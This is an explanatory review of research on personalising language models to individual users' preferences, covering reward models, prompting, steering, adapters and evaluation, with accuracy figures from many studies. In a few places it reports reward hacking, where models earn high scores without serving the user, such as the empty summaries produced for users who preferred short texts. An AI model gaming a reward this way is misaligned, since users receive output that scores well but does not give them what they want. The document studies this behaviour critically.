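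Variational preference learning (VPL) stores nothing about the user in advance. In Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, an encoder network takes a set $D_u$ of one person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector $z$, which the reward model then uses alongside the text. Training maximises

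$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\log p(\text{choice}\mid x,y_1,y_2,z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation is high when $z$ predicts the person's choices. The KL term keeps the distribution $q$ near a fixed prior $p$, so that the reward model learns to handle the range of vectors a new user might have. A new user's comparisons only need to pass through the encoder, and the spread of the resulting distribution indicates how uncertain the model still is. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so one user's scores can be on a far larger scale than another's. The method therefore rescales them before training a language model. Poddar and colleagues report gains of 10% to 25% over ordinary RLHF and distributional preference learning.

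GPO also works from examples, but it is trained to predict preferences from small samples. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a training process that repeatedly splits a group's known preferences at random into a context and a set of targets, and the model learns to predict the targets from the context. Because the context varies in size, the model learns to work with few examples. After training, a new group's few preferences are given to the model as context, and its weights stay the same. The method was designed for groups, but it also beat the shared model on simulated individuals in Dong and colleagues' test with new users, described earlier.

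Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) apply in-context adaptation on a much larger scale in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*. They built AlignX, a dataset of more than 1.3 million personalised preference examples organised by psychological and behavioural dimensions. One of their two methods conditions the model directly on a representation of the user's persona, and the other predicts the user's preferences as an intermediate step. They report an average accuracy gain of 17.06% over existing methods across four benchmarks, and say the models also perform well with limited user data and unfamiliar preferences.

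### Written preference profiles

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of weights, which is hard for a user to inspect, with text. Given three of a user's past choices and a new prompt, the model writes a description of what the user probably wants in this situation, turns it into weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. In one example from the paper, a user's profile put most weight on helpfulness for a music recommendation, and added a criterion for philosophical engagement when the same person asked about moral responsibility. By contrast, the effect of a fixed user vector can change with the prompt only through the shared features.

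P-GenRM is first trained on evaluations written by OpenAI's o3 model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for picking the response the user preferred and for covering preferences the user had stated. A last stage adds harder comparisons. To reduce the effect of errors in any one profile, the model can write several profiles of the user and average the scores. It can also add scores based on the profiles of similar users.

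P-GenRM was 72.7% accurate on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, filtered to favour users with distinctive tastes, while a shared reward model was 67.2% accurate. Averaging 16 profiles and adding eight similar users raised P-GenRM's accuracy to 75.9%. Before reinforcement learning, P-GenRM scored 66.8%, so the written profile alone doesn't explain its gain over the shared model.

Results on PRISM are less flattering to the other methods. Both columns give accuracy in per cent, but the two studies used different selections of data and different base models, so only figures within a column are comparable:

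| Method | Bose and colleagues, new users | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| GPO | – | 57.3 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 59.0 | 56.7 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | – |
| P-GenRM, one profile | – | 65.3 |

VPL and PAL did worse than the shared model in both studies. Bose and colleagues found that PAL was 70.8% accurate for users whose comparisons were in the training data, almost the same as LoRe, so PAL's weakness was in generalising to new users. In each study, the researchers' own method performed best, which makes independent comparisons important.

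### What to ask a new user

How many comparisons a newcomer must make depends partly on which ones the developer chooses. PReF picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. It keeps a matrix that records how much the user's past comparisons reveal about each direction in feature space:

$$H = \beta I + \sum_s \sigma'(\lambda\cdot d_s)\, d_s d_s^{\top}$$

The sum runs over past comparisons, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve, and $\beta$ is the penalty on large weights. The best next pair has the feature difference $d$ that maximises $\sqrt{d^{\top}H^{-1}d}$.

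Ruth first chooses a short casual answer over a long formal one. With $\beta = 1$, another pair of that kind then scores 1.20, while a short formal answer against a long casual one scores 1.41, so PReF would show her the second pair next. Her choice would distinguish a taste for brevity from a taste for informality. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

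Later questions tend to add less. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), the win rate on one benchmark rose from 52% with no questions to 65% with one and 85% with an average of five. Reaching 96% took 21 questions. On a second benchmark, it took 34 questions to reach 86%. The gain from more answers also depends on the learning method. On Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users, VPL and PReF scored about the same after five answers, at 78% and 77%. After 20 answers, PReF had reached 85%, while VPL had levelled off at 80%. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL's hidden vectors barely changed as examples accumulated.

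P-GenRM needs fewer comparisons, but its accuracy still depends on how many a user has made. On the Chatbot Arena data, it was 60% accurate with one past choice, 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth did not improve it. With only one or two choices, it was less accurate than the shared model, which needs none from the user. A cautious developer would use the shared model until a user had made three choices.

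Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM with three past interactions per user on questions from a different source. They used it to rank six language models by their answers in three subject areas and compared each ranking with one derived from other AI judges. The average rank correlation was 0.638, against 0.619 for a general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters. With only six models, that difference amounts to two adjacent models swapping places in one of the three rankings.

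Real people answer inconsistently, which limits what a short questionnaire can reveal. A perfectly consistent user's answer can carry up to one bit of information, so 15 answers could in principle distinguish 32,768 types of user. The 68% repeat rate in the three-day retest described earlier implies that people pick their favourite at most 80% of the time. At that rate, each answer carries at most 0.28 bits, and 15 answers carry at most about 4.2 bits, enough to distinguish roughly 18 equally common types. Results from simulated users can therefore make cold start look much easier than it is.

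People could instead describe what they want. PRISM's participants had each written instructions for a model, and Shenfeld and colleagues used simulated judgments to compare these instructions with PReF. Answers generated from the written instructions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time, while PReF's answers did so 77% of the time after five comparisons.

### When users are diverse enough

Well-chosen questions don't help if the shared features can't express what a user cares about. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks when a developer can learn good features from a fixed population of users. In each round a random user asks something, the model offers several responses, and the user picks one. The model then refits the features and every user vector. Its regret is the average reward users lose by receiving the model's top-ranked response instead of their true favourite.

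Kang proves that if users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. Otherwise, for any learner in a broad class, it grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. When the developer learns from a fixed dataset instead, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret below $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so halving that regret takes a fixed number of extra comparisons.

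To define diversity, let $g(x,y)$ be an error in the shared features. It changes user $u$'s predicted reward by $\lambda_u \cdot g$, and the average squared change across users is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda_u\cdot g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[g^{\top} G\, g\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\lambda_u\lambda_u^{\top}\big]$$

Kang's condition is that this quantity stays above a positive minimum for every feature error that would change the best response, even when the estimated user vectors are slightly wrong. The condition holds whenever $G$ has full rank, meaning that the user vectors together cover every direction in feature space. Ruth at (1, 0) and Karl at (−1, 0) don't cover the formality direction, so an error in that feature affects neither of them. Adding a user at (0, 1) would give $G$ full rank.

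The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to several options, that the factorised reward is exactly right, and that the true parameters lie in a closed, bounded set on which rewards vary continuously. It also assumes that, for almost every prompt, each user has a best response that beats all others by at least some fixed margin. This last assumption is strong for text, where changing one word usually gives a response that is nearly as good. Kang defends it by arguing that modellers can reasonably treat imperceptible differences as no difference.

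The fixed margin also seems to make the diversity condition hold automatically. If the user vectors are almost right and a feature error affects no user's rewards, the model's scores are almost right for every user, so the margin prevents the error from changing any user's best response. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets supports this reading, since it follows from the other assumptions without requiring diversity. The simulations can't show whether the reading is correct, because the reported test of diversity used a case that satisfied the condition.

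Diversity matters more for people who arrive later, whom the theorem doesn't cover. If Ruth and Karl supplied all the training data, a badly learned formality feature wouldn't affect them, but it would make the model less accurate for a newcomer who cared about formality. Earlier guarantees by Park and colleagues for the same kind of reward assume that users' vectors span the whole feature space.

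### Users these models serve badly

Methods that describe people as mixtures of others also can't represent some combinations of preferences. Suppose a model has two prototypes, one who wants short formal answers and one who wants long casual ones. Every mixture of the two lies on the line between them, so the model can't represent someone who wants short casual answers, however much data it has. PReF's weights can be negative, so it can reverse a known preference, but it can't add a missing feature either.

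Using data from similar users doesn't solve this problem. When Zhang and colleagues scored responses using only eight similar users' profiles, accuracy on PRISM was 57.7%, below the shared model's 63.3%. Adding eight similar users' profiles to 16 of the person's own helped, but adding 16 lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 64.6%.

Personalised models can also repeat the pooled objective's bias towards common tastes. The features and encoders are still fitted to everyone's comparisons together, so widespread preferences have the most influence on them. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured the effect on two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP, which they arranged so that some preferences were rare. In the first, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have least support among the others. In the second, it consists of three preference types, each held by 5% of users. These were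 the accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

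On DSP, VPL and GPO did far worse than guessing for minority users, as the shared model did, despite having information about each user.

PAFO starts from a personalised model trained on all users and continues training a separate copy on each minority group. These specialists are much better for their own group but much worse for everyone else. On DSP, minority accuracy reached 82.7% while majority accuracy fell to 49.4%. PAFO then trains a single final model to match, for each comparison, both the user's actual choice and the reward gap predicted by the specialist for that user's group. PAFO needs group labels only during training.

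Most of the improvement over the shared model came from P-RLHF's user embeddings, which PAFO also uses. PAFO added about five points for minority users, and it beat giving minority data more weight by less than two points. PAFO also requires the developer to know which users are in the minority before training starts, though majority-vote accuracy is one way to find them.

Reward models can predict rare tastes about as well as common ones. Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM's users into 50 groups of very different sizes according to their inferred preferences. P-GenRM's average accuracy was 65.2% with groups weighted equally and 65.3% with comparisons weighted equally, so small groups fared about as well as large ones. Accuracy still ranged from 58% to 75% across individual groups.

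## Changing what the model writes for a given user

A reward model may predict that Ruth will prefer a short explanation of heat pumps, but the language model still has to write one. Developers can tell the model about her in its prompt, intervene while it writes, or change its parameters. These are the main methods, roughly in order of how much they cost to set up:

| Method | What the developer stores for each user | Extra work at use |
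|---|---|---|
| Instructions or a profile in the prompt | A short text | Reading the text |
| Retrieved examples | The user's past choices or writing | Searching them and reading the results |
| Prompt rewriting | The user's past conversations | Running a second model before the first answer |
| Reward-guided decoding | A user vector or similar | Scoring possible words or whole answers |
| Activation steering | One or more lists of a few thousand numbers | A small addition for each token |
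| Model merging | A weight for each preference | Combining models, then running the result |
| A separate adapter | Often millions of parameters | Loading the adapter |

### Adding information to the prompt

The simplest method is to put a description of the user's preferences before their question, such as "Ruth likes answers of two or three sentences." Products that save this text between conversations often call it custom instructions. Ruth can read and correct the text, and the method works with any language model, including one that another company runs. However, the model has to process the extra text every time, and it may ignore the text or apply it where it doesn't fit.

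If Ruth hasn't described her preferences, the developer can search her history for items similar to the new request and add them to the prompt as examples. This in-context learning depends heavily on the search. In *PrefReward* (2026), two standard search methods barely helped models that hadn't been trained on the task, partly because they retrieved irrelevant material.

Retrieval did better when Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, using a model already trained on each task. They used LaMP, a benchmark of how well a model reproduces a person's own labels and writing. When the task was to tag films as each user would, retrieved examples raised accuracy from 47.0% to 55.2%, while separately trained parameters for each user reached 61.9%. On news categories, retrieval scored 81.7% and the separate parameters 80.1%. Retrieval hardly helped with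 predicting product ratings. Reproducing someone's past writing is also a different task from giving them the answer they would prefer, since a person who writes long emails may still want short explanations.

Personal information in the prompt can distract a model from the task. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, had an AI judge score answers both for how well they suited a user's profile and for how well they completed the task:

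| Prompt | Fit to the user | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 5.41 | 8.48 |
| With past conversations | 6.94 | 7.89 |
| With examples of the user's preferences | 6.86 | 7.94 |
| Rewritten to suit a persona | 6.22 | 7.42 |
| Rewritten by PPOpt | 7.20 | 8.26 |

In the researchers' own method, PPOpt, a small language model reads the user's past conversations, writes a description of the user, and then rewrites the first request of a new session. If Ruth typed "How does a heat pump work?", the assistant might receive a request for a two-sentence explanation in everyday language. The researchers first trained the small model to imitate examples written by GPT-5.2, then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate descriptions and rewritten prompts that led to better answers than the originals.

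The rewriter does not change the assistant's parameters, so it also works with closed models. In one test with GPT-5.2 as the assistant, the score for fit rose from 7.66 to 8.66, while task completion fell from 8.53 to 8.24. But the training conversations came from simulated users, and AI judges supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so some of the improvement may reflect what AI judges like. A rewriter could also override what a user wants on a particular day, for example by asking for a short answer when Ruth has decided to buy a heat pump and wants the details.

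### Guiding each word with a reward model

Reward-guided decoding uses the reward model while the language model writes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general formula. With a reward that also depends on the user $u$, the score of a possible next token $t$ is

$$\text{score}(t) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid x, a) + w\, r(x, a{+}t, u)$$

where $a$ is the answer so far, $a{+}t$ is that answer with the new token added, and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. The model then picks each token with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{wr}$. This is the same adjustment as in the exact solution for preference training, with $w$ in place of $1/\beta$, but it happens one token at a time and changes no parameters.

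Suppose the model has written two sentences about heat pumps and has a 30% chance of stopping there. With $w = 2$, if Ruth's reward is 1 point higher for stopping than for continuing, the chance of stopping rises to 76%. If Karl's reward is 1 point lower for stopping, the chance falls to about 5%.

The reward model has to judge unfinished answers, which is difficult because a promising opening can lead to a poor ending. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) notes that many token-by-token methods only approximate the best choice of a whole answer. Developers can instead generate several complete answers and show the user the one with the highest score. This avoids judging fragments but multiplies the computation needed for writing, and it can't help Karl if all the answers are short.

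*SyRuP* (2026) uses guided decoding to make models follow their instructions more closely. It scores only the most likely tokens at each step, because scoring the whole vocabulary would take a lot of computation. With ten candidates per step, a 300-token answer still needs 3,000 scores, although a reward model designed for this purpose can produce all ten scores for a step at once.

Errors in the reward model also affect the answer directly. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user, even the best of the leading models scored below 76% accuracy in every subject area. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward learned from one person's limited feedback is especially prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without giving the user what they want. The empty summaries that P-RLHF produced for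 users who always chose the shorter text are an extreme example. Raising $w$ strengthens both the personalisation and the effect of these errors, which may be one reason why examples in the prompt have beaten reward-guided methods in some comparisons.

### Steering the model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list, the steering vector $v$, to the activations $h$ at a chosen layer:

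$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The developer sets the strength $\alpha$. To make a vector for formality, a developer can have the model write many formal and informal answers, average the activations for each kind, and subtract one average from the other. *SteerX* (2025) describes methods that derive the vector from one user's history instead.

For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a steering vector takes up about 8 kilobytes, and adding it takes almost no computation. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) proposes keeping each user's steering data on their own device and updating it from their feedback.

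Steering vectors work much better for some preferences than for others. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 writing traits on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal tone were among the easiest traits to produce in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Many vectors also had much less effect when the models wrote summaries and emails than when they answered the simple questions used to create the vectors.

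Combining preferences was harder still. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two vectors at once, average trait strength fell by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the method and the model. In the Llama model, the method that lost the least trait strength averaged 56 for coherence, below the 75 they had required for single vectors. Another method scored 88 for coherence but lost 23 points of trait strength. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the traits at all. This approach may therefore fail for a user with only three preferences, such as one who wants short, informal answers without analogies.

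One response is to choose the vectors for each request. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) combines a single vector for a user's lasting habits with others retrieved for the current request. *FleetPilot* (2026) computes a new vector for each query and keeps relevant text from the user's history in the prompt. It warns that stronger steering may not produce more of the intended behaviour, and that a vector may capture something other than the preference. If all of Karl's detailed messages were about engineering, for instance, his vector might push the model towards engineering as well as detail.

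### Merging models trained for different preferences

Developers can also train one model for each preference and combine them when a user arrives. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, did this with three pairs of opposites: simple or expert, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for each of the six preferences. For a user who wanted one option from each pair, they then averaged the parameters of the three matching models:

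$$\pi^* = w_1\pi_1 + w_2\pi_2 + w_3\pi_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

Six models cover eight combinations, a small saving, but with ten pairs of preferences, only 20 models would be needed to cover 1,024 combinations. The developer can also add a new preference without retraining the existing models. A user's settings take up almost no space, but each combination in use needs its own full set of merged parameters in memory.

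With GPT-4 as the judge, merged models beat a model given the same preferences in its prompt 55% of the time, not counting ties. Human judges chose the merged models 62.5% of the time. However, a single model trained on all eight combinations beat the merged models in 56% of human comparisons. Merging therefore seems to work better than simple prompting but less well than training for the combination directly. The users in these tests stated their preferences outright, so the method still needs another way to find out what Ruth wants.

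Averaging two models' parameters is not generally guaranteed to produce a model that works. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which introduced a similar method, relies on the observation that models trained from the same starting point can usually be averaged without much loss. The paper's mathematical guarantee covers only a simplified case.

### Small adapters for each user

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and leaves the original model unchanged. It uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ with an inner dimension of 8 hold 65,536 in total. A personal adapter can change the model's behaviour without taking up room in the prompt, but it may overfit when the user has little history.

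Most of the work comes from repeating the training for each user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) points out that training a separate adapter for every user is hard to do at scale or in real time. A hypernetwork avoids this because it is a shared network that takes information about a user and immediately outputs an adapter for them. In Sui and colleagues' film-tagging test, a hypernetwork reached 52.1% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for the unpersonalised model, but fell well below the 61.9% reached by separately trained adapters.

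Much of what these personal adapters learn is shared across users. Sui and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each user and looked for directions of change that the adapters had in common. In the adapters of users not included in that search, 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes.

They therefore built LINEUP, which trains a bank of 32 small components on many users' data. For each request, it shortlists components based on the user's history, then uses the request to decide how to combine four of them. It also learns eight numbers for each user that make a small additional correction. The separate adapters had 4.19 million parameters each and took up 8.6 gigabytes for 1,024 users. LINEUP needed about 151 megabytes in total, and each additional user added 16 bytes, not counting the user's history.

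LINEUP had the best average results on all six LaMP tasks, although the tests used the fairly old Llama-2-7B model. On film tagging it scored 64.5%, and 63.4% without the eight personal numbers. The score fell to 58.5% when it did not use the current request and to 49.7% when it shortlisted components at random. Most of the benefit came from choosing shared components that suited both the user and the request.

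### Choosing what matters for the request

Selecting the relevant information also helped when the model already had a detailed profile of the user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a 57-question survey to measure how 959 Americans prioritised Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as security, achievement and tradition. They picked 152 test profiles that were as different from one another as possible, with eight for each value, and had an AI model write 1,501 scenarios, each asking for advice about a conflict between two values.

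For each scenario, a classifier rates the relevance of every value, $r_v$, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplies this by $u_v$, which measures how far the user ranks the value above or below their own average:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

It then selects the two values with the highest scores. Suppose a user is thinking of leaving a secure job for a more ambitious one. Their profile gives tradition 1.5, self-direction 1.2, achievement 1.0 and security 0.4. If the respective relevance ratings are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, the scores are 0, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.4. The method selects achievement and self-direction, although tradition is the user's most important value overall.

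The researchers tried putting the selected values in the prompt, steering with a vector for each value, and using a LoRA adapter for each value, trained with DPO. All users shared the same 19 vectors and 19 adapters, so the only personal data was the profile. The main tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and paired every profile with 132 scenarios held back for testing. An AI judge rated which values each answer expressed. The first column below is the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's priorities, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The second is a separate AI judge's rating of the answer's logic, out of 5.

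| Method | Match with the user's values | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| User's demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Whole value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

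Demographic information added almost nothing. The four methods that used only the prompt or no personalisation ranked in the same order with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With that model, using selected values in the prompt scored 0.354, and using the whole profile scored 0.214.

Selected values seem to beat the whole profile largely because the prompt also named up to two relevant values that the user considered unimportant and told the model to give them less weight. When the researchers removed that instruction, the match fell from 0.363 to 0.295 on the scenarios they used for this check, almost the same as for the whole profile. Telling the model which relevant values to give less weight seems to matter at least as much as telling it which to prioritise.

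Gârbacea argues that prompts can guide a model's surface behaviour but don't easily change how it reasons, and that combining prompts with training will probably work best. The combination did work best in the table, but adapters alone were no better than a good prompt. The strongest personalisation also lowered the logic scores. Part of that drop may come from bias in the AI judge, which gave a sample of answers from adapters and prompting together 3.41 for logic, while people gave the same sample 3.88.

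All the methods worked less well for people who ranked values such as power and achievement highest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that these values conflict with the model's cautious, helpful tendencies. Even with adapters and prompting combined, the match ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on the user's top value.

These results measure whether an answer reflects a profile, not whether the person would prefer it. Human readers also saw only a small effect from prompting. They rated how strongly the selected values came through at 4.62 out of 6 for prompted answers and 4.44 for ordinary ones. Conflicts between values may also be rare at the start of ordinary conversations. Of 10,000 opening requests to chatbots, 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved such a conflict.

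### When training on inferred preferences makes answers worse

Poole and Jahanbakhsh built their training pairs to express particular values. More often, a developer has only what a user wrote, such as product reviews, and no record of alternatives the user rejected. To use DPO, the developer must then invent the rejected text in each pair. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* shows that training on such pairs can make the model worse at writing like the user.

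The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B on the writing of 50 users with long histories. They then continued with DPO, using several ways of choosing the pairs. These are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words the model's text shares with what the user really wrote:

| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' writing only | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
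| DPO, user's text against a random model response | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by CoPE's rule | 0.236 | 0.392 | 0.112 | 0.341 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by DICE's rule | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| DPO, gradient-aligned pairs | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Two earlier methods, CoPE and DICE, generate several responses and use the model's own probabilities to infer which is better. But a response with a high probability may not suit the user. Suppose one response scores 0.30 for similarity to the user's writing and another scores 0.45, but the model gives the first a higher probability. If the developer marks the first as preferred, DPO trains the model to favour the response that is less like the user's writing.

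The paper asks when a DPO step also improves the user's expected score, $q$. The step raises the probability of the preferred response $y^+$ and lowers that of the rejected one $y^-$. If these two changes affect largely separate parts of the model and are about the same size, the improvement is roughly proportional to

$$\sigma(-\hat z)\,\big(q(y^+) - q(y^-)\big)$$

Here $\hat z$ estimates how far the model has already moved towards the preferred response. The second factor must be positive for the step to help, and the first reduces the value of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A pair with a score gap of 0.20 and $\hat z = 3$ has a value of about 0.01. If the model ranks a pair incorrectly, with $\hat z = -1$, a gap of 0.10 gives a value of about 0.07. The method generates ten responses to each prompt and trains on the most valuable pair.

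This explains how badly chosen pairs can do harm, but not why DPO failed when the preferred response was the user's own text, which made the score gap as favourable as possible. The paper suggests that such pairs are weak training signals, perhaps because the model can tell them apart too easily. The comparison also favours the new method, because the paper used ROUGE both to choose that method's training pairs and to measure success. Measured by METEOR instead, ordinary DPO did slightly better on book reviews.

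Developers can ask users what they prefer instead of guessing, if they don't ask too often. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use automatic scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity to identify the trade-offs a user has already accepted. They then skip comparisons whose answers follow from those trade-offs and ask the user about the rest.

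### Memory in ChatGPT

ChatGPT personalises its answers with a feature called Memory. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings. One covers details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The other lets it draw on past conversations, so it might suggest Thai food for lunch to someone who once mentioned liking it. ChatGPT doesn't retain everything from past chats, so OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything it should always keep in mind. Ruth would do better to save her preference for short answers than to rely on past chats.

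Since April 2025, ChatGPT has used a background process called "dreaming" to pick out useful information from users' chats, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%.

AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026) reports that users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and check which sources contributed to a personalised reply, although some accounts lack some of these controls. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a detail completely to delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats and files, and to disconnect any app that contains it. The company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

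It is less clear how ChatGPT selects memories. When the user chiemi_baba asked about this on OpenAI's forum, in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, another user could only point to the help pages and explain that memory isn't a complete, searchable archive. The features are consistent with a system that adds selected text to the prompt, but OpenAI's descriptions of the settings don't establish this or show whether ChatGPT also uses steering or personal adapters.

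One user's saved memories can also affect other users' answers. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* explains that the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Ruth's saved preference could then affect her own answers and also the training of the model she and Karl both use.

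## Checking whether personalisation works

A personalised reward model for Ruth can fail in several ways. It may not predict which of two answers she would choose. It may predict her choices well but steer the language model badly. It may also steer the language model towards answers that score highly but that Ruth likes no better than the earlier ones. Most published tests check only the predictions, because this requires nothing beyond past choices held back from training.

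### From predicting choices to writing answers

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on both predicting preferences and generating text. They trained reward models with up to half a billion parameters and used them for reward-guided decoding in language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

They introduced policy accuracy to check the steering. For each finished response, they add up the scores that reward-guided decoding assigns to its tokens. Policy accuracy is the share of a user's held-out comparisons in which the response the user chose has the higher total. It can be low even when the reward model is accurate, because the language model's own probabilities may outweigh the reward, or the reward model may score unfinished text inaccurately.

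These are the main results. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of new users' choices that each reward model predicted correctly. The last shows the word overlap, measured by ROUGE-1, between the titles the 7-billion-parameter model wrote for research papers and the papers' real titles.

| Method | Reddit summaries | PRISM, full test set | Paper titles | ROUGE-1 of written titles |
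|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 73.7 | 64.5 | 85.0 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 82.6 | 56.5 | 65.6 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 62.7 | 51.5 | 45.8 |
| PAL | 87.0 | 62.5 | 53.8 | – |
| VPL | 68.7 | 60.3 | 43.6 | 37.6 |
| No reward model | – | – | – | 45.5 |
| Author's past examples, chosen at random | – | – | – | 47.4 |
| Author's past examples, retrieved by similarity | – | – | – | 48.9 |

Personalisation worked on the Reddit summaries, where LoRe predicted choices about 9 points better than the shared model. Its policy accuracy was about 81%, compared with 62% to 65% for the language model alone. PAL predicted choices even better, but its design doesn't support reward-guided decoding. Bose and colleagues had found a gain of only about 2 points for LoRe on Reddit summaries. The two versions of the data probably differ, since Rezk and colleagues describe theirs as simple binary preferences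 about style.

Methods that predicted users' preferences accurately didn't always steer the language model well. PReF's policy accuracy was 50% or lower, so its guidance made the language model worse at ranking the summaries. Rezk and colleagues ranked the methods by reward-model accuracy and by policy accuracy, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was between 0.08 and 0.31.

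On PRISM, no personalised method beat the shared reward model. The paper's main text reports 77.9% for the shared model, but this is based on one test item for each of 139 users. On the full test set, the shared model scored 64.5% and PReF, the best personalised method, scored 62.7%. The small sample also weakens the paper's claim that VPL overtook the shared model once each was used to guide a language model. VPL's largest lead, 66.4% to 64.5%, is a difference of fewer than three test items, and the shared model was slightly ahead with the two largest language models.

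LoRe's result on PRISM reverses the one Bose and colleagues reported, in which LoRe beat a shared model by 10 points. Rezk and colleagues blame such discrepancies on released code that didn't reproduce published results, a lack of shared baselines, and inconsistent choices of dataset. Rezk and colleagues also used small reward models, so LoRe might still do better when built on a stronger one.

### Topic and taste in Pref-LaMP

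The paper titles come from Pref-LaMP, a benchmark that Rezk and colleagues built to test the writing itself. It pairs researchers' abstracts with the titles they gave their papers. In each comparison, the preferred title is the author's own and the rejected one comes from a different paper on a similar subject.

The shared reward model picked the author's title 85.0% of the time and LoRe 65.6%, but the titles written under their guidance scored the same. Those titles scored only half a point more than titles written with no reward model, so neither reward model seems to have changed the writing much. Retrieving eight of the author's past comparisons and showing them to the language model worked better than guided decoding in models with at least 3 billion parameters, but worse in the two smaller models.

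Across all the methods, accuracy at ranking titles correlated slightly negatively with the quality of the titles written (τ between −0.11 and −0.15). Rezk and colleagues suggest that the negative values reflect reward hacking, but with only about ten methods, values that close to zero could easily be chance. Either way, a developer who picked the most accurate reward model would have had no reason to expect better titles.

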